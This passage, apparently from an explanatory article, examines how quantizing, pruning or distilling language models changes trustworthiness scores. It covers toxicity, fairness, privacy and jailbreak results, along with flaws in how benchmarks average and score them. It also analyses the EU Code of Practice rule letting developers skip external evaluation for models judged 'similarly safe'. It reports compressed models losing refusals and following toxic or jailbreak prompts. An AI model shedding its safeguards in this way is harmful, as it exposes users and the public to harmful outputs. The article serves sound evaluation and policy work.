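| 3-bit GPTQ (Llama 2 Chat) | About 50 points on toxicity and 30 on unfamiliar inputs |

MMLU, a test of general knowledge, would have given little warning of the 3-bit failures. At 3 bits, the AWQ model lost only 3 points and the GPTQ model about 8.

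The 4-bit result is an average over three random samples of the text that guides the rounding. With GPTQ, scores for fairness, ethics and misleading examples varied by more than 5 points between samples, so a single compressed model could score below the average.

### Refusals and answer formats

Some quantized models scored higher than their originals, partly because of how the benchmark treats refusals. In the fairness test, the model predicts whether a person has a high income, and the score depends on the gap between its error rates for men and women. Hong and colleagues count a refusal as a prediction of "no", so a model that refused every question would have no gap and appear perfectly fair. The 8-bit version of Llama 2 Chat improved on fairness but refused more than half of the questions, which made it useless for the task. The 4-bit GPTQ version improved without refusing more than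 the original, which is better evidence of a real gain.

The largest gain was in ethics, where the model has to recognize immoral actions. Llama 2 Chat's score rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with 4-bit GPTQ and to 62.8 with 4-bit AWQ. Refusals count as correct here, but the 4-bit GPTQ model refused less often than the original, so extra refusals can't explain its gain. The improvement disappeared at 3 bits. Hong and colleagues note that such gains often occur where the original does badly, which leaves more room for improvement.

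*Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025), another study of compressed models, scores ethics only on scenarios where the model gives a definite answer. Suppose a model is shown 100 immoral actions, calls 45 wrong and 15 acceptable, and refuses to judge the other 40. Its score is 85% if refusals count as correct and 75% if they are left out. If compression made the model judge those 40 actions with the same accuracy as the first 60, the first score would fall to 75% and the second wouldn't change.

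Answer format caused some of the 3-bit GPTQ model's drop in scores. On unfamiliar inputs, it often answered "neg" or "pos" instead of "negative" or "positive", or gave no answer. On MT-Bench, which grades multi-turn conversations out of 10, it scored 2.89, compared with 6.42 for 3-bit AWQ and 7.00 for the original. Despite a standing instruction to avoid toxic content, it also answered about 80% of the toxicity prompts, while the higher-precision versions answered 10% to 60%. Hong and colleagues suggest that it did badly on both the unfamiliar inputs and the toxicity prompts because it had become worse at following instructions. More lenient scoring might have reduced the drop on unfamiliar inputs, but not the toxicity.

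### What later studies confirm or change

Von Rad and colleagues tested newer models on TrustLLM, a benchmark that covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. The table gives each compressed version's score as a percentage of the original's, with Llama-3.1-8B first and Qwen2.5-7B second. In the last row, the two models were compressed with different methods, Minitron-Width for Llama and Low-Rank Clone for Qwen.

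| Version | Truthfulness | Robustness | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit | 90.9 / 92.8 | 98.9 / 101.6 | 100.3 / 100.2 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 93.0 / 94.4 | 97.2 / 102.9 | 99.3 / 99.8 |
| Wanda, two in four weights removed | 55.7 / 87.2 | 73.4 / 97.4 | 72.0 / 92.3 |
| Pruned and distilled | 54.3 / 96.2 | 79.1 / 101.5 | 86.2 / 94.6 |

These results support the earlier finding that 4-bit quantization does less damage than pruning half of the weights. The damage from pruning also depended heavily on the model. The same Wanda setting lowered Llama's truthfulness score by 44% and Qwen's by only 13%.

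Von Rad and colleagues also compared how well 17 compressed versions kept their general performance with how well they kept each kind of trustworthiness. Truthfulness, robustness and ethics tracked performance closely, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90. Safety (−0.04), fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) showed no significant correlation. They conclude that good performance doesn't indicate that a model has kept its safety, fairness or privacy.

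This evidence is weaker than it looks. With 17 versions, a correlation of 0.36 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.72, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. All three measures also have scoring problems, which tend to weaken correlations.

- **Privacy.** The published leakage scores match a plain average of the rate at which a model refuses to reveal email addresses and two rates at which it discloses them. More disclosure therefore raises the score. After SparseGPT removed half of Llama's weights, the model refused slightly more often and disclosed about half as much, yet its leakage score fell from 31.39 to 26.52, which counts as a loss of privacy.
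- **Fairness.** One component comes from predictions about income. The results table says lower values are better, but the calculation rewards higher ones, so either the label or the calculation is wrong. Llama's AWQ version keeps 67.5% of its fairness as published. Reversing this component would give about 168%.
- **Safety.** GPTQ reduced Llama's safety score to 84.4% of the original's entirely because of the jailbreak test, where the share of safe replies fell from 86.97% to 37.00%. The automated judge for that test agreed with a human on only 8 of 13 replies. Several jailbreak figures also recur exactly in unrelated rows, possibly through a copying error.

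The advice to test safety, fairness and privacy directly is still sound, given what happened to toxicity in the 3-bit GPTQ model. But the correlations don't show that these properties are independent of performance.

Asante and colleagues tested three versions of low-rank factorization on Llama 2 13B and Qwen2.5-7B, at several degrees of compression. This method replaces a large table of weights with the product of two smaller ones. A table with n rows and m columns contains nm numbers, while the two smaller tables together contain r(n + m), where r is a size the developer chooses. If n and m are both 4,000 and r is 500, 16 million numbers become 4 million.

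Fairness declined, whereas 4-bit quantization had improved it. Ethics scores fell when the prompt contained no examples, but adding examples partly restored them. Compression didn't make the models more likely to reveal emails from their training data, but it made them worse at protecting personal details that a user had mentioned earlier in the conversation. A single privacy score could easily hide this difference, although leaks from the conversation may matter more to someone using an assistant.

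Asante and colleagues also report that compressed models were generally more robust to altered text, but they measure robustness as the drop in accuracy from ordinary to altered text. As with image classifiers, that drop can shrink only because the compressed model makes more mistakes on ordinary text.

### Three baselines for three decisions

An evaluator who wants to know what compression changed should compare the compressed model with its original. But the hypothetical company with the phone app could also ship a smaller model that its developer trained at that size, or use a different compression method. The original can't be the baseline for either choice because it doesn't fit on the phone.

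Hong and colleagues show how much the baseline can matter. At 8 bits, a 13-billion-weight model takes up about 13 GB, roughly the same as a 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits. The 8-bit models scored almost as well as their 13-billion-weight originals. But the smaller uncompressed models beat those originals by more than 5 points on three or four dimensions, depending on the model, and fairness was always one of them. The 8-bit versions had the same weaknesses, but also kept the larger models' advantages in general knowledge, ethics and resistance to misleading examples.

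Part of the smaller chat model's lead over Llama 2 13B Chat on unfamiliar inputs is an artifact of scoring. The 13B model tended not to begin with its answer, so the benchmark cut off the reply before the answer appeared and marked it wrong. An original that is scored unfairly is a poor baseline, because a compressed model can appear to improve just by changing its answer format.

*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared small models with compressed larger ones on four TrustLLM dimensions. The table shows the four small models, all uncompressed, and two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The overall score is the average of the four dimensions.

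| Model | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2O-Danube3-500M | 61.92% | 29.02% | 56.85% | 43.27% | 47.76% |
| MobiLlama-500M | 55.79% | 32.33% | 48.02% | 45.69% | 45.46% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 51.47% | 48.59% | 60.16% | 47.45% | 51.92% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 65.71% | 27.56% | 62.42% | 48.99% | 51.17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4-bit AWQ | 73.83% | 38.97% | 68.64% | 71.89% | 63.33% |
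| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4-bit GPTQ | 78.63% | 40.38% | 67.34% | 69.07% | 63.86% |

The compressed larger model scored more than 11 points higher overall. Lin, Zhu and colleagues say that quantized models did better on every dimension, but SmolLM2-360M had the best privacy score by about 8 points. The comparison is reasonably fair on memory, since 1.5 billion weights at 4 bits take up about 0.75 GB and 360 million at 16 bits take up about 0.72 GB. It is less clearly fair on speed, since Lin, Zhu and colleagues estimate that the 4-bit model often takes up to 1.2 to 1.5 times as long per token as the uncompressed 0.5-billion-weight model.

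They conclude that compressing a reliable large model is better than using a small one, but their other results make this hard to accept as a general rule. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 64.90% before compression, while the 4-bit versions of the larger Qwen2.5-3B scored 55.13% and 56.00%. The outcome depended heavily on which larger model they compressed.

To choose between compression methods, a developer needs versions that use about the same memory and time to run. Removing half the weights may not save as much memory as halving the bits per weight. Von Rad and colleagues found that their pruned Llama-3.1-8B models still took up 14.96 GB, as much as the original, because the software stored the zeros. Removing two weights in every four reduced the response time from 955 to 588 milliseconds, but removing the same share without a fixed pattern barely changed it.

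Two of their versions make a better match because both take up 8.50 GB on disk. One is SmoothQuant, which rounds weights and activations to 8 bits, and the other is Minitron-Width, a pruned and distilled model. SmoothQuant kept 90.8% of the original's truthfulness score and 98.2% of its robustness score, compared with 54.3% and 79.1% for Minitron-Width. The match isn't perfect, since SmoothQuant used 20.30 GB of graphics memory while running and Minitron-Width used 13.67 GB. In this setup, a developer with a 16 GB graphics processor could run only Minitron-Width, the less trustworthy of the two.

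### Matching the conditions and showing the whole curve

In *What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020), Blalock and co-authors recommended that researchers compare pruning methods on the same architectures and datasets, test several levels of compression, and publish the full curve of quality against size or speed. This advice applies equally well to other kinds of compression.

Papers can report different baseline scores for the same model. Yang and colleagues point out that the uncompressed LLaMA-7B has a perplexity of 12.62 in one paper and 5.68 in another, where lower is better. In their own benchmark, LLMCBench, a version pruned with Wanda scored 7.09, which is worse than 5.68 but would look like a large improvement over 12.62. Evaluators should therefore rerun the original model in their own test setup instead of copying its score from another paper.

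The text used to guide compression also matters, because a sample that suits one method may not suit another. When von Rad and colleagues replaced general web text with reasoning problems, a SparseGPT version of Llama-3.1-8B improved from 36.9% to 55.0% on mathematics problems. The same change lowered the score of an AWQ version of Qwen2.5-7B by about 25 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Using the same text for every method controls one source of variation, but an evaluator who wants each method's best result has to tune the text for each method separately, and to a similar extent.

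Testing a model at several compression levels can reveal a sharp drop in performance that testing at one level would miss. GPTQ versions of Llama 2 Chat scored 6.85 on MT-Bench at 8 bits, 6.55 at 4 bits and 2.89 at 3 bits. But the drop doesn't occur at the same level for every model. Lin, Zhu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B's overall score fell only from 64.90% to 63.32% when GPTQ reduced the model to 3 bits. Their benchmark didn't include toxicity, where the earlier study found its largest loss.

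They also found that GPTQ usually beat AWQ at 4 bits, whereas Hong and colleagues found AWQ more reliable. Many of the gaps in the newer study are only a point or two, and Singh's audit found that such rankings can reverse when the text sample changes.

In their study of shortened reasoning, Zeng and colleagues plot full curves for versions of Qwen3-8B, showing each trustworthiness measure separately against the average length of the model's reasoning. A reader can then rule out any version that reasons at greater length and is less trustworthy than another. The choice can differ by measure, and no single dimension suffered most across all their models. Similar plots for quantization and pruning would have memory or speed on the horizontal axis.

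### How an overall score hides harm

In an average over several dimensions, a gain on one can cancel losses on the others. The table shows two examples from Lin, Zhu and colleagues, who used Wanda to prune four of every eight weights from Gemma-1.1-7B and two of every four from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dimension | Gemma, original | Gemma, pruned | Llama, original | Llama, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 82.19% | 74.87% | 81.29% | 59.61% |
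| Privacy | 60.13% | 52.70% | 49.16% | 42.22% |
| Robustness | 68.90% | 63.57% | 71.62% | 47.27% |
| Fairness | 44.73% | 54.50% | 36.03% | 72.04% |
| Overall | 63.99% | 61.41% | 59.52% | 55.29% |

Gemma's overall score fell by only 2.6 points, although the model lost more than 5 points on each of three dimensions. Llama lost 22 points on ethics and 24 on robustness, but its fairness score doubled, which limited the overall loss to 4.2 points.

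The gain in fairness may be a sign of damage. One TrustLLM test pushes the model to say which of two social groups it prefers. Von Rad and colleagues also found higher scores on this test after pruning Llama in the same pattern, and they suggest that the pruned model had become worse at following the instruction to choose. If so, the model's overall score rises because of a failure that would make it less useful everywhere else.

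Averaging can also hide harm within a single dimension. Hong and colleagues found that quantization made Llama 2 Chat agree with stereotypes more often under an ordinary system prompt, but changed little under prompts designed to provoke bias, partly because the model refused to answer those. An average of the two settings understates the harm that ordinary users encounter.

LLMCBench combines its measures with a formula that is even more forgiving. It divides the compressed model's accuracy by the original's for robustness and for truthfulness, then takes the root mean square of the two ratios. With one ratio for each dimension, the formula is

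score = 100 × √[(r₁² + r₂²)/2]

Suppose a compressed model has 1.3 times the original's robustness score and 0.6 times its truthfulness score. The squares are 1.69 and 0.36, their average is 1.025, and the square root is about 1.01. The compressed model therefore scores 101, slightly above the original's 100, even though its truthfulness score is 40% lower.

Yang and colleagues say they chose this average to prevent outliers from skewing the results. But squaring gives larger ratios more weight, so high outliers skew the score more than they would skew an ordinary average. When two models have the same ordinary average, the one with more uneven ratios scores higher. For example, a model with two ratios of 0.95 has the same ordinary average as the model above but scores only 95.

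The ordinary average of 1.3 and 0.6 is 0.95, and the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 0.88. Von Rad and colleagues use a geometric mean for efficiency so that one strength can't mask a weakness, but they use an ordinary average for trustworthiness, where masking is arguably more dangerous. Even a geometric mean can mask a weakness, since ratios of 1.67 and 0.6 give about 1. Reporting the lowest ratio alongside any average would show the reader where the worst loss is.

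Ratios have another weakness when a model can score well by guessing. On a test with two possible answers, a model that guesses gets about 50%. If the original scored only 55%, a compressed model that had lost the ability completely would keep 91% of its score. This may help explain why LLM-Pruner had the best trustworthiness score of the pruning methods in LLMCBench (94.09) but the worst general performance score (68.61).

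### What a fair results table must show

Combining results that Lin, Zhu and colleagues published in separate tables gives a fairer comparison. The sizes here are estimated from the nominal number of weights, so real files will be somewhat larger.

| Version | Size | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 16-bit original | 6 GB | 80.13% | 40.48% | 68.79% | 29.99% |
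| Qwen2.5-3B, 8-bit GPTQ | 3 GB | 80.26% | 40.35% | 68.70% | 29.54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, uncompressed | 3 GB | 77.52% | 40.89% | 69.38% | 71.82% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit GPTQ | 1.5 GB | 80.43% | 44.98% | 68.75% | 29.82% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit AWQ | 1.5 GB | 79.00% | 40.93% | 68.49% | 32.10% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 8-bit GPTQ | 1.5 GB | 77.68% | 41.08% | 69.13% | 71.85% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 3-bit GPTQ | 1.1 GB | 80.02% | 41.32% | 68.65% | 29.13% |

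The table contains all three baselines. Compared with its original, the 3-billion-weight model barely changed at any bit-width, except for a 4.5-point rise in privacy with 4-bit GPTQ. That rise is probably a quirk of that file, because it didn't occur at 8 bits, at 3 bits or with AWQ. At equal size, the smaller model was about 40 points ahead on fairness and 1 to 3 points behind on ethics. An overall score would have put the smaller model about 9 or 10 points ahead, without showing that the lead came almost entirely from fairness.

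When two sizes of the same model differ by 40 points on fairness, the table should also show the result of each fairness test, since a quirk in one test could explain the difference. The table still needs the number of test items, the rate of disagreement with the original, and the share of answers that were refusals or unusable. It should give a range of scores for each compressed version, based on several text samples, along with measured memory use and response times on the device that will run the model. If a version had extra training, the table should include an uncompressed model with the same training. Lin, Zhu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B's overall score rose from 54.85% to 56.45% after distillation from a larger model, but without that control, the extra training alone could explain the gain.

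## A European rule that compares a model with a safe reference model

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lets a developer skip some safety duties for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed. The developer has to compare the two models, so its choice of baseline, metric and margin affects which duties apply. Compressed models are natural candidates for this exemption because the developer usually still has the original.

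### Who the Code covers

Independent experts wrote the Code, which was published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's official page for the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Companies that sign the Code can follow it to show that they meet the Act's obligations, although this isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance another way.

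The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the comparison rule. This chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It requires them to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, such as risks to privacy.

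The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. They warn that the threshold may soon cover hundreds of models. The hypothetical company with the phone app is almost certainly outside the chapter's scope, but a developer that releases a 4-bit version of its own much larger model could be within it.

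In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Neither Meta nor Reflection AI, the developer of Beam, was on the list. The underlying rules have applied since August 2025. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice from Portugal's trade agency AICEP, the Commission's AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models already on the market.

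The Commission's page showed no amendment to the Code in September 2026, and guidance issued since the Code has focused mainly on parts of the chapter other than the comparison rule. In July 2026 the AI Office and the signatories discussed how to monitor models after release. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office also said that companies may rely on "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. These clauses typically let a developer relax its safeguards because competitors' models already pose a similar risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, covers who within a company is responsible for managing risk.

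### Whether a compressed version is a separate model

Under the chapter's glossary, one model can have many versions, for example with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. When a developer assesses risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any that people use widely. The assessment would therefore cover a widely used 4-bit version even if the developer regarded it as the same model as the original.

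For comparisons between models, "model" means a single version. A developer that wants to use the comparison rule for its 4-bit version therefore has to compare that version with one particular reference version. It can't treat the 16-bit version's refusal rate and the 4-bit version's capability scores as results for one model.

Even if a developer treats the 4-bit file as another version, it must do a new assessment if compression has changed the model materially. Before releasing any model, a developer has to send the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable. If a deliberate change materially undermines that explanation, the developer has to repeat the risk assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version. It may reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate. A large loss of refusals could trigger this duty, but only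 if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe it occurred.

### What can serve as the reference

Appendix 2.1 sets three conditions for a "safe reference model", which a developer can use as the baseline for a particular systemic risk:

1. The model was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has passed a full risk assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report.
2. The developer knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for the developer's own models and for any model on which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights.
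3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

An older model can therefore qualify as a reference without having gone through the chapter's full assessment. The reference also doesn't have to be the compressed model's original, although only a comparison with the original would show whether compression increased the risk.

### The three conditions for a similarly safe model

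Appendix 2.2 also applies to each risk separately, so a compressed model may be "similarly safe or safer" for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. The developer must first identify the ways the new model could cause harm, and the model qualifies only if the developer does not reasonably foresee any that differ materially from the reference model's.

The chapter calls tracing these paths to harm "risk modelling". According to the glossary, people often use "threat modelling" to mean the same thing, but that term has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. The wider term suits a chapter that also covers accidents and loss of control, where there may be no attacker. The chapter does describe attackers in its rules for protecting model weights, including a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend on one operation.

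Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant "light-weight benchmarks", within a negligible margin of error. Small increases in capability are acceptable if they don't materially increase the risk. A high score counts as dangerous under this condition because a model that knows more about pathogens, for example, could give an attacker more help.

The third condition is that the developer knows of no difference in the model's design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially. The developer must also have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased.

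The developer has to include "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for uncertainty about the second and third conditions and in its knowledge of the reference model. The chapter gives no number for this margin. It is a buffer, not an acceptable loss like the margins in Singh's audit, so greater uncertainty should make the status harder to get.

The chapter's standards for model evaluations fill part of this gap. Developers must run the lightweight benchmarks under the same measure as their other evaluations, and that measure requires scientific rigour. The glossary's examples of rigour include large enough samples, tests of statistical power, control of confounding variables, and blinding of human annotators. A comparison that used 50 questions and two different chat templates would be unlikely to meet this standard.

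### What a developer gains

A developer whose model qualifies can skip several forms of outside scrutiny:

| Part of the chapter | Duty that no longer applies | Risks for which the model must qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 3.5 | Having independent external evaluators test the model | The risk they would test |
| Measure 3.5 | Giving independent evaluators free access after release | The risk they would study |
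| Measure 7.6 | Updating the Model Report every six months, for a developer's most capable models | Every systemic risk identified |
| Measure 10.2 | Publishing a summary of the Model Report | Not specified |

The developer must still send the AI Office a Model Report justifying how both models meet their conditions. The AI Office can therefore check the comparison, but the public may never see it. Even without the exemption, a developer must publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

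If the reference model later stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. Six months is a long time for a compressed model with public weights, because people can keep using the copies they have downloaded, regardless of what the developer finds. A serious incident involving the original could require an earlier update, since the chapter lists incidents with similar models as a reason to revisit a Model Report.

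### A hypothetical 4-bit version

Suppose a developer has released the weights of a 16-bit model that qualifies as a safe reference model for biological and chemical risk, and now wants to release a 4-bit version. Suppose also that each capability benchmark has 1,000 questions.

| Test | 16-bit reference | 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Biology benchmark | 62% | 60% |
| Chemistry benchmark | 58% | 57% |
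| Refusal of harmful requests | 95% | 70% |

The 4-bit version probably meets the first condition, since attackers can already download the original and ask it the same questions. It might not if the 16-bit model were available only through an API. Releasing the 4-bit weights would then let people run the model without the company's filters, and the chapter lists a developer's release method as a possible source of risk.

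Both capability scores fell, but whether they meet the second condition also depends on sampling error. If the two versions disagree on 10% of questions, the standard error of each difference is about 1 point. The one-sided 95% upper limit for the change in biology is then about −0.4 points, which supports the claim that the score did not rise. For chemistry the limit is about +0.6 points, so the developer would need to justify treating a rise of that size as negligible or use more questions.

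Refusals can also distort the capability scores. If the original refuses some of the biology questions, its score understates its capability, and a 4-bit version that refuses less may score higher without being more capable. The chapter requires evaluation teams to have the resources to find refusals that artificially lower capability estimates. It also calls for access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards.

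The model should fail the third condition because it refuses fewer harmful requests. The chapter lists training a model to refuse certain requests as a safety mitigation, and the share of harmful requests the model doesn't refuse has risen from 5% to 30%. A 2-point fall in biology knowledge is unlikely to make up for that.

The developer might reply that if the original's risk was acceptable because the model knew too little to help an attacker, losing refusals might not materially increase that risk. This is reasonable if the original's assessment didn't depend on refusals. The developer might also argue that someone with the weights could have retrained the original to stop refusing. This argument is weaker, because retraining takes skill and resources, while anyone who downloads the 4-bit version gets a model that has already lost its refusals.

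The developer would have found none of this if it had run only the two capability benchmarks. The third condition refers to "known" differences, and a developer that hasn't measured refusals doesn't know that they fell. That ignorance could still be hard to defend, because published tests have found large refusal losses in some 4-bit models, and those findings might count as reasonable grounds for concern. But the condition doesn't explicitly require the developer to test the compressed version's refusals.

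Adding refusals to the lightweight benchmarks might not solve the problem. Read literally, the second condition is met by any score no higher than the reference model's, so a fall in refusals from 95% to 70% would pass. If the developer instead scored the same replies by the share of requests not refused, the rise from 5% to 30% would fail. The AI Office probably wouldn't accept the literal reading, because the signatories agree to interpret the chapter in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The rule would be clearer if it required that capability scores not rise and safety scores not fall.

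### Whether a light test is enough

The main argument for a light test is that fully evaluating every derived model would repeat a lot of work. The chapter says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and that developers may not find enough qualified external evaluators. A developer might release one model at several bit-widths, and the evidence suggests that 8-bit versions usually behave very much like their originals, so evaluators may learn more from testing a new model. In *EU AI Act*, its March 2025 comments on a draft of the Code, Hugging Face welcomed the effort to avoid duplicating work on derived models.

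The argument against the light test is that it measures the wrong thing for many compressed models. Compression rarely makes a model much more capable, so most compressed models will meet the benchmark condition whether or not their safeguards survived. The decision then depends mainly on the third condition, where the developer has the most control over the available information. Meeting the conditions also removes the external evaluators, who might have found a problem the developer missed.

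GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* warns that the existing requirements give developers considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risk, and that their results are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The AI Office may therefore struggle to tell whether two developers mean the same thing by "similarly safe".

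Small changes could also accumulate. A developer might compare an 8-bit version with the original, then a 4-bit version with the 8-bit one, and accept a small loss each time. The chapter is unclear on whether a model that went through the lighter process can become the next reference. Comparing every compressed version with the fully assessed original would avoid this.

A light test is still reasonable for derived models if it covers the safeguards that the original's assessment relied on. Comparing the two versions' refusal rates would cost far less than a full external evaluation and would easily detect a 25-point loss. A developer that found a material loss would have to do the full assessment.

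### When developers have to test again

The Code leaves much of the timing of evaluations to developers. Each signatory has to write a safety framework that describes and justifies its "trigger points", the stages at which it will run extra, lighter evaluations. The chapter's examples include elapsed time, the amount of computation used in training, and changes in who can use the model. Compression isn't among them, but a developer could add it.

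A template from METR (2025), a research organization that evaluates AI models, includes a section on similarly safe or safer models. Developers can adapt this section for their own frameworks, but it isn't any developer's policy. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI has outlined how its safety work fits the Code, but such a general account doesn't establish a rule for compressed models.

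A framework would be useful for compressed models only if it listed quantization, pruning and distillation as trigger points and specified which safety tests the developer will repeat on the released file. Reflection AI's tests of all three versions of Beam show that such testing is practical, but publishing results once doesn't commit a developer to testing its next compressed model.
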